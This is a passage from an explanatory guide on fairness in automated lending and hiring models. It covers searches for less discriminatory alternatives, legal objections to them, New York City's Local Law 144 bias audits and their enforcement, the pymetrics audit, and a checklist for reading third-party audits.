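A less discriminatory alternative may exist because models with nearly the same overall accuracy can misjudge different people. To look for one, the developer trains many candidate models with different inputs, settings or random starting points. Some methods also penalise the gap between groups during training. In FinRegLab's comparison, automated searches of this kind worked much better than dropping suspect inputs.

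The developer then tests each candidate model on people left out of the training data and plots its accuracy against its impact ratio. The developer can discard any model that another beats on both measures, then choose among the rest, where a better impact ratio comes only with lower accuracy.

Suppose a lender tests four models on 10,000 people, 8,000 from group A and 2,000 from group B, and already knows whether each person repaid. It sets each model's cut-off to approve exactly 6,000 people, so that no model looks better just because it is more lenient or strict. A model is then more accurate if fewer of the people it approves default.

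| Model | Group A approved | Group B approved | Impact ratio | Defaults among 6,000 loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (current) | 5,040 (63%) | 960 (48%) | 0.76 | 300 |
| 2 | 4,920 (61.5%) | 1,080 (54%) | 0.88 | 303 |
| 3 | 4,840 (60.5%) | 1,160 (58%) | 0.96 | 330 |
| 4 | 4,960 (62%) | 1,040 (52%) | 0.84 | 336 |

The lender can discard Model 4, since Model 2 has both a higher ratio and fewer defaults. Model 2 also looks like a clear improvement on the current model, and its three additional defaults could easily be due to chance. If Models 1 and 2 each approve 300 people whom the other rejects, and about 15% of those people default, chance would typically produce a difference of about nine defaults. The lender would struggle to argue that only its current model meets its business need.

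Model 3 is a harder choice. It and the current model might each approve 500 people whom the other rejects, with 105 defaults among Model 3's 500 and 75 among the current model's. Chance would typically produce a difference of about 12, so the 30 extra defaults are probably not due to chance alone. At a loss of $5,000 each, they would cost $150,000, or $25 per loan. Compared with Model 2, Model 3 approves 80 more people in group B but has 27 more defaults.

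### Objections to the search

The law does not specify how much accuracy a lender or employer must give up. Some limit is reasonable, since defaults harm borrowers as well as lenders. But the same loss can look large or small depending on how the lender describes it. Model 3's loss, for example, is 10% more defaults than the current model, or 0.5% fewer repaid loans. A lender should therefore set its limit in money before it sees the candidate models, and compare that limit with the losses it tolerates elsewhere, such as the decline in performance it accepts before retraining a model.

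In hiring, accuracy may be the wrong thing to protect. If past performance reviews undervalued women, a model that assesses women correctly will seem less accurate when the developer tests it against those reviews.

A more fundamental objection is that the search is itself disparate treatment. Giving the model each applicant's race as an input would treat applicants who differ only in race differently, which the law forbids. Penalising the gap during training is less clearly illegal. The finished model gives people with the same finances the same score, but the developer chose its weights partly to help one group. The CFPB's new commentary covers proxies that a lender designs with the intention of "advantaging" people based on a protected characteristic, and a court could apply that to such a model. The cautious approach is to train every candidate model without group labels and use the labels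 only to compare the finished models. Race still influences which model the lender picks, but not how any model scores applicants.

Defenders of the search can cite *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 Supreme Court case about a city that threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because few minority candidates had done well. The Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would make it liable for disparate impact. But it also said that, before giving a test, employers may consider how to design it to give everyone a fair opportunity. Choosing a model before anyone applies is closer to designing a test than to discarding the results. This argument doesn't cover adjusting scores or cut-offs by race afterwards, which US law has banned for employment tests since 1991.

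If comparing models by their effect on each group were unlawful, employers could not look for the alternatives that the third step of a disparate-impact case requires. Supporters of disparate-impact liability see this as a reason to allow the comparison, and critics as a reason to abolish the liability.

Switching from the current model to Model 2 would add 120 approvals in group B but remove 120 in group A. The best defense of switching is that nobody is entitled to a particular model when two are equally accurate, and the choice between them would otherwise be arbitrary. This defense is weaker for Model 3, which is less accurate. A lender could avoid the loss to group A by approving more people in total, but it would have to accept more defaults.

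Finally, the improvement may disappear on new applicants. Suppose the lender trains 200 models that all have a true impact ratio of 0.76, and each decides differently from the current model on about 200 people in group B. By chance, a typical model will approve about 14 more or 14 fewer people in that group than the current one. If the models' errors are independent, the luckiest of the 200 will approve about 39 more, which raises its measured ratio to 0.80. That model would seem to pass the four-fifths rule, but its ratio would fall back to about 0.76 with the next set of applicants.

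To guard against this, the lender should choose a model using one set of data and then measure its accuracy and impact ratio on data it did not use in the search. The improvements in FinRegLab's comparison persisted when the researchers tested the models on new applicants, so a search can produce real gains. The lender should repeat the measurements once the model is in use, because the mix of applicants may change.

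## Judging an audit done by someone else

Employers usually buy hiring tools from vendors, and often get the bias audit from the vendor too. Regulators, journalists and rejected applicants also depend on other people's audits. A reassuring result may mean that a tool treats groups similarly, or that the auditor had too little access to find a problem. To tell which, a reader needs to know what data the auditor had, who chose the questions and what the auditor left out.

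### What New York City requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using an automated tool to screen people for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it in July 2023. The law covers tools that use statistics or machine learning to produce a score, ranking, category or recommendation, even if the employer uses them only at an early stage.

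The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a model's score and a recruiter's rating equal weight can therefore argue that the law does not apply. The law also does not cover rules that staff write entirely by hand, such as an automatic rejection for a career break, or tools that search a résumé bank for people to invite, since those people have not yet applied.

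The auditor must calculate the selection or scoring rates and impact ratios described earlier, including for combined groups. The employer then posts a summary with these figures, the number of applicants in each group, the source of the data, and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, but each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

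The required audit does not cover age or disability, both of which are at issue in the Workday lawsuit. The auditor does not have to check whether chance could explain a gap or whether the tool predicts job performance. The law sets no minimum impact ratio and does not require employers to act on a bad result, although they must still obey other discrimination laws. Illinois's human rights law, by contrast, has directly prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026).

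New York's rules on data leave auditors a lot of freedom. An employer can rely on an audit of other companies' applicants if it has contributed its own data or has never used the tool, and the companies need not be hiring for similar jobs. If there is too little real data, the auditor can use "test data", for which the city sets no standards. However, auditors are not allowed to estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses. The ban avoids the errors of methods such as BISG, but an employer that never asks applicants about race may end up with an audit based on test data or on other companies' applicants.

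An auditor is not independent under the rules if they helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, or if, during the audit, they work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. The vendor can still collect the data and commission the audit, so an auditor who wants to be hired again next year has a reason to avoid upsetting the vendor.

### What employers have published

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours searching for audits that employers and vendors had posted. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits. The reports covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, although an industry study found that more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software. Much of that software may fall outside the law, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does, so an outsider usually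 can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

Fifty-three percent of the audits included at least one impact ratio below 0.8, always for a racial or combined group. But many lacked the information needed to interpret their ratios. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and in several these applicants far outnumbered the rest. The researchers could not identify the job in 62% of the audits.

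Of the 44 reports, 16% used test data. Some auditors invented applicants and gave them random scores. Random scores produce similar results for every group no matter how the tool works, so these audits provide no evidence about the tool.

Different employers also seemed to have posted the same results. According to Gerchick and colleagues, reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue probably drew on the same analyses. The city's pooling rules may allow this, but a reader can't tell how many of the applicants had applied to the company that posted the report. Some employers and auditors also replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address, so a reader comparing years may need saved copies.

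### Enforcement of the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits government agencies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. DCWP had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits. They blamed DCWP's procedures, noting that its staff had not used the agency's own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

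DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find violations. Mayuga (2025), then the agency's commissioner, told the city council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that the agency had received few complaints about the law, that it had no special expertise in AI or discrimination, and that the previous administration had given it no new resources to make up for this. The low number of complaints is weak evidence that employers were complying, because when the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, 75% never reached DCWP.

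DCWP has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* advises employers to prepare for stronger enforcement. DCI performs these audits, so it benefits if employers take that advice, but DCWP has become more aggressive in general. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reported in November 2026 that the agency had more money and staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and that its early focus included algorithmic decision-making.

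It is less clear that stricter enforcement has changed much for hiring tools. The early cases in Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) involved issues such as delivery workers' pay and illegal job-placement fees. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how automated tools affect employees. Stricter enforcement should lead more employers to publish audits, but it would not make them much more informative. Gerchick and colleagues found that only a small share of the problems they identified came from breaking the rules.

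### The pymetrics audit

Wilson and colleagues had far more access in 2020 than New York's law requires. The company gave them its source code, internal documents, working files from seven client projects, and the full data for one of those projects. They first confirmed that the code calculated impact ratios correctly for both sexes and five racial groups, and that the models did not use race or sex as inputs.

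The auditors tried to trick pymetrics' software by supplying skewed training data, as a dishonest client might, including samples with too many White men. The software either produced a model that passed the four-fifths rule or produced no model. An employee could still have released a model without testing it, so pymetrics required one data scientist to complete a checklist of more than 100 questions and another to review it.

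Missing data was another possible weakness. Black players tended to have more missing game results than other players, and pymetrics filled the gaps with the median for all players, the least accurate of the seven methods the researchers tried. But when they retested one of the company's models using a more accurate method, it still passed the four-fifths rule at cut-offs up to 80 out of 100. An employer with a stricter cut-off would need a separate test.

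Wilson and colleagues concluded that pymetrics had passed, and they listed the audit's limits in detail. They had agreed beforehand not to question the four-fifths rule as the standard and not to examine combined groups, such as Black women. They also did not audit customised models or the company's yearly retests of models already in use. Without auditing those retests, they could not have found the adverse impact on real applicants that Bommasani and colleagues later reported.

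Pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant to the researchers' university, and the researchers received all the money before delivering their findings. They kept their tests secret from the company and could publish any result after giving it 30 days to fix problems. They also published the contract and budget. The researchers argue that expecting auditors to work for free would exclude people who have no other funding.

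These safeguards reduced the pressure to give a favourable verdict, but they could not make up for a narrow scope. A reader should check who paid for the audit and also which questions the client excluded.

### What each kind of access can support

The table compares four kinds of access. An auditor may have more than one.

| What the auditor has | Example | What the auditor can establish | What remains unknown |
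|---|---|---|---|
| Published figures | Gerchick and colleagues | Whether the figures are complete and consistent, and how much missing labels could change them | Why a gap exists, and often which jobs or employers it affects |
| Ability to submit applications | Gao and colleagues | Whether changing a name or another signal changes the decision | Selection rates among real applicants |
| Real decisions and group labels | Bommasani and colleagues | Selection rates and impact ratios for each job, and whether chance could explain the gaps | What caused the gaps, and how people without labels fared |
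| The model and its code | Wilson and colleagues | Which inputs the model uses and how the developer tests it | Outcomes for real applicants |

More technical access does not always produce better evidence about discrimination. An auditor who has only a list of decisions and each applicant's race can find a gap between racial groups that someone with the complete source code would miss. But the list can't show whether the model uses a proxy for race, which someone with the code could find.

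Vendors should match their claims to the evidence. *AgentFairBench*, which tests AI agents on invented applicants, describes itself as a screen to use before deployment, not a compliance audit. If changing only the name reverses a decision, that is evidence about how the model decides, not an impact ratio. A vendor with a clean result from such a test can report that changing names made little difference to those applications, but not that the tool selects real groups at similar rates.

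An auditor with more than one kind of access can answer harder questions. Bommasani and colleagues had real decisions and could also calculate how each pymetrics model would score people who had never applied for its position. Every applicant would have been recommended by at least one model. Yet 4% of the people who applied for ten positions were not recommended for any of them, which is more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. An audit of a single employer could not have detected this pattern. The study still had gaps, because only 40% of applicants had reported their race.

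### A checklist for readers

| Question | What can go wrong | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Whose applicants are in the data? | Pooling employers or jobs hides gaps in individual positions | Separate results for the employer's own jobs |
| How many people have no group label? | The missing people could change the ratios | Their number and selection rate, and a range for each ratio |
| Which groups did the auditor drop? | A tool may treat a small group badly without anyone noticing | Counts for every group, with several years combined if necessary |
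| Which stage and cut-off did the auditor test? | An earlier filter or a stricter cut-off creates a gap | Results for everyone who applied, at the cut-off the employer uses |
| Did the auditor test only one format? | A gap may appear in rankings or realistic prompts but not in simple scores | Tests of every output the employer uses, with its real prompt |
| How small a gap could the audit detect? | A small test finds "no significant difference" because it is weak | A detection floor or confidence interval |
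| Are there outcome figures beside any explanation? | A chart of the model's inputs looks clean while outcomes are unequal | Selection rates by group |

Pooling results across jobs can mislead even when the jobs are similar. Across the management positions that pymetrics screened, the impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.87, but 9 of the 34 positions showed adverse impact before correction for multiple tests. Bommasani and colleagues call reporting only pooled results an "improper, or at minimum an incomplete" reading of federal guidance (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

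Verdicts without figures also call for caution. Gerchick and colleagues describe a vendor that said its audit had ensured its screening features were free from bias, but the public version of the audit seemed to omit the number of applicants in each group. Another problem is that one auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when the race or sex of most applicants was unknown. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

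### Applying the checklist to the city's sample audit

New York City's rules include a hypothetical audit of a tool that screens résumés and schedules interviews, to show employers what a compliant audit looks like. This is the example used earlier to illustrate combined groups. In it, men and women have almost equal selection rates, and every impact ratio for a single racial group is at least 0.84.

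A sensible first step is to check the arithmetic. The table for race lists 408 Hispanic applicants, of whom the tool selected 204. The table for combined groups lists 395, of whom it selected 172. Thirteen extra applicants can't account for 32 extra selections, so at least one table is wrong. The combined table is probably right, because its totals match those in the table for sex. Using the combined table's figures lowers the Hispanic selection rate from 50% to 43.5% and the impact ratio from 0.97 to 0.84. The gap with White applicants is then about 8 percentage points and statistically significant (z ≈ 2.6). Gerchick and colleagues found inconsistent figures in real audits too.

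The sample combines data from several employers without separating the employers or their jobs, so an employer that posted this audit would have shown almost nothing about its own hiring.

Another 250 people had an unknown sex or race. Gerchick and colleagues calculate the widest possible range for a ratio by assuming that all 250 belong to one group. For Black applicants, whose ratio is 0.84, the range is 0.51 to 1.27 if White applicants' selection rate stays the same. That range is too wide to be useful, and the assumption behind it is unrealistic. If the 250 people have the same racial mix as everyone else, about 38 of them are Black, and the range narrows to 0.77 to 0.94. The ratio would fall below 0.8 only if the tool had selected fewer than 7 of those 38. The vendor knows how many of the 250 the tool selected, and publishing that number could narrow the range further, but the rules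 don't require the vendor to do so.

The sample does better on small groups because it includes all of them, even those the auditor could have omitted under the 2% rule. But it doesn't include confidence intervals or the smallest gaps the audit could reliably detect. With only 41 Native American applicants, that minimum was a 22-point gap with White applicants, so the group's ratio of 0.85 is neither reassuring nor alarming.

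It is also unclear which stage of hiring the audit covers. Under the city's definition, "selected" can mean that the tool recommended someone or that the employer moved them forward, and the sample has no information about people whom an earlier filter rejected. The audit reports outcome figures instead of an explanation of the model, which is the right choice for this purpose. However, it includes no matched-application test, so a reader can't tell whether names or other signals of race affected the decisions.

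An employer considering this tool could reasonably conclude that, across the vendor's clients, the tool selected men and women about equally often but selected Black applicants, and probably Hispanic ones, less often than White applicants. Before using the tool, the employer should ask the vendor to correct the Hispanic figures and provide separate results for jobs like its own.
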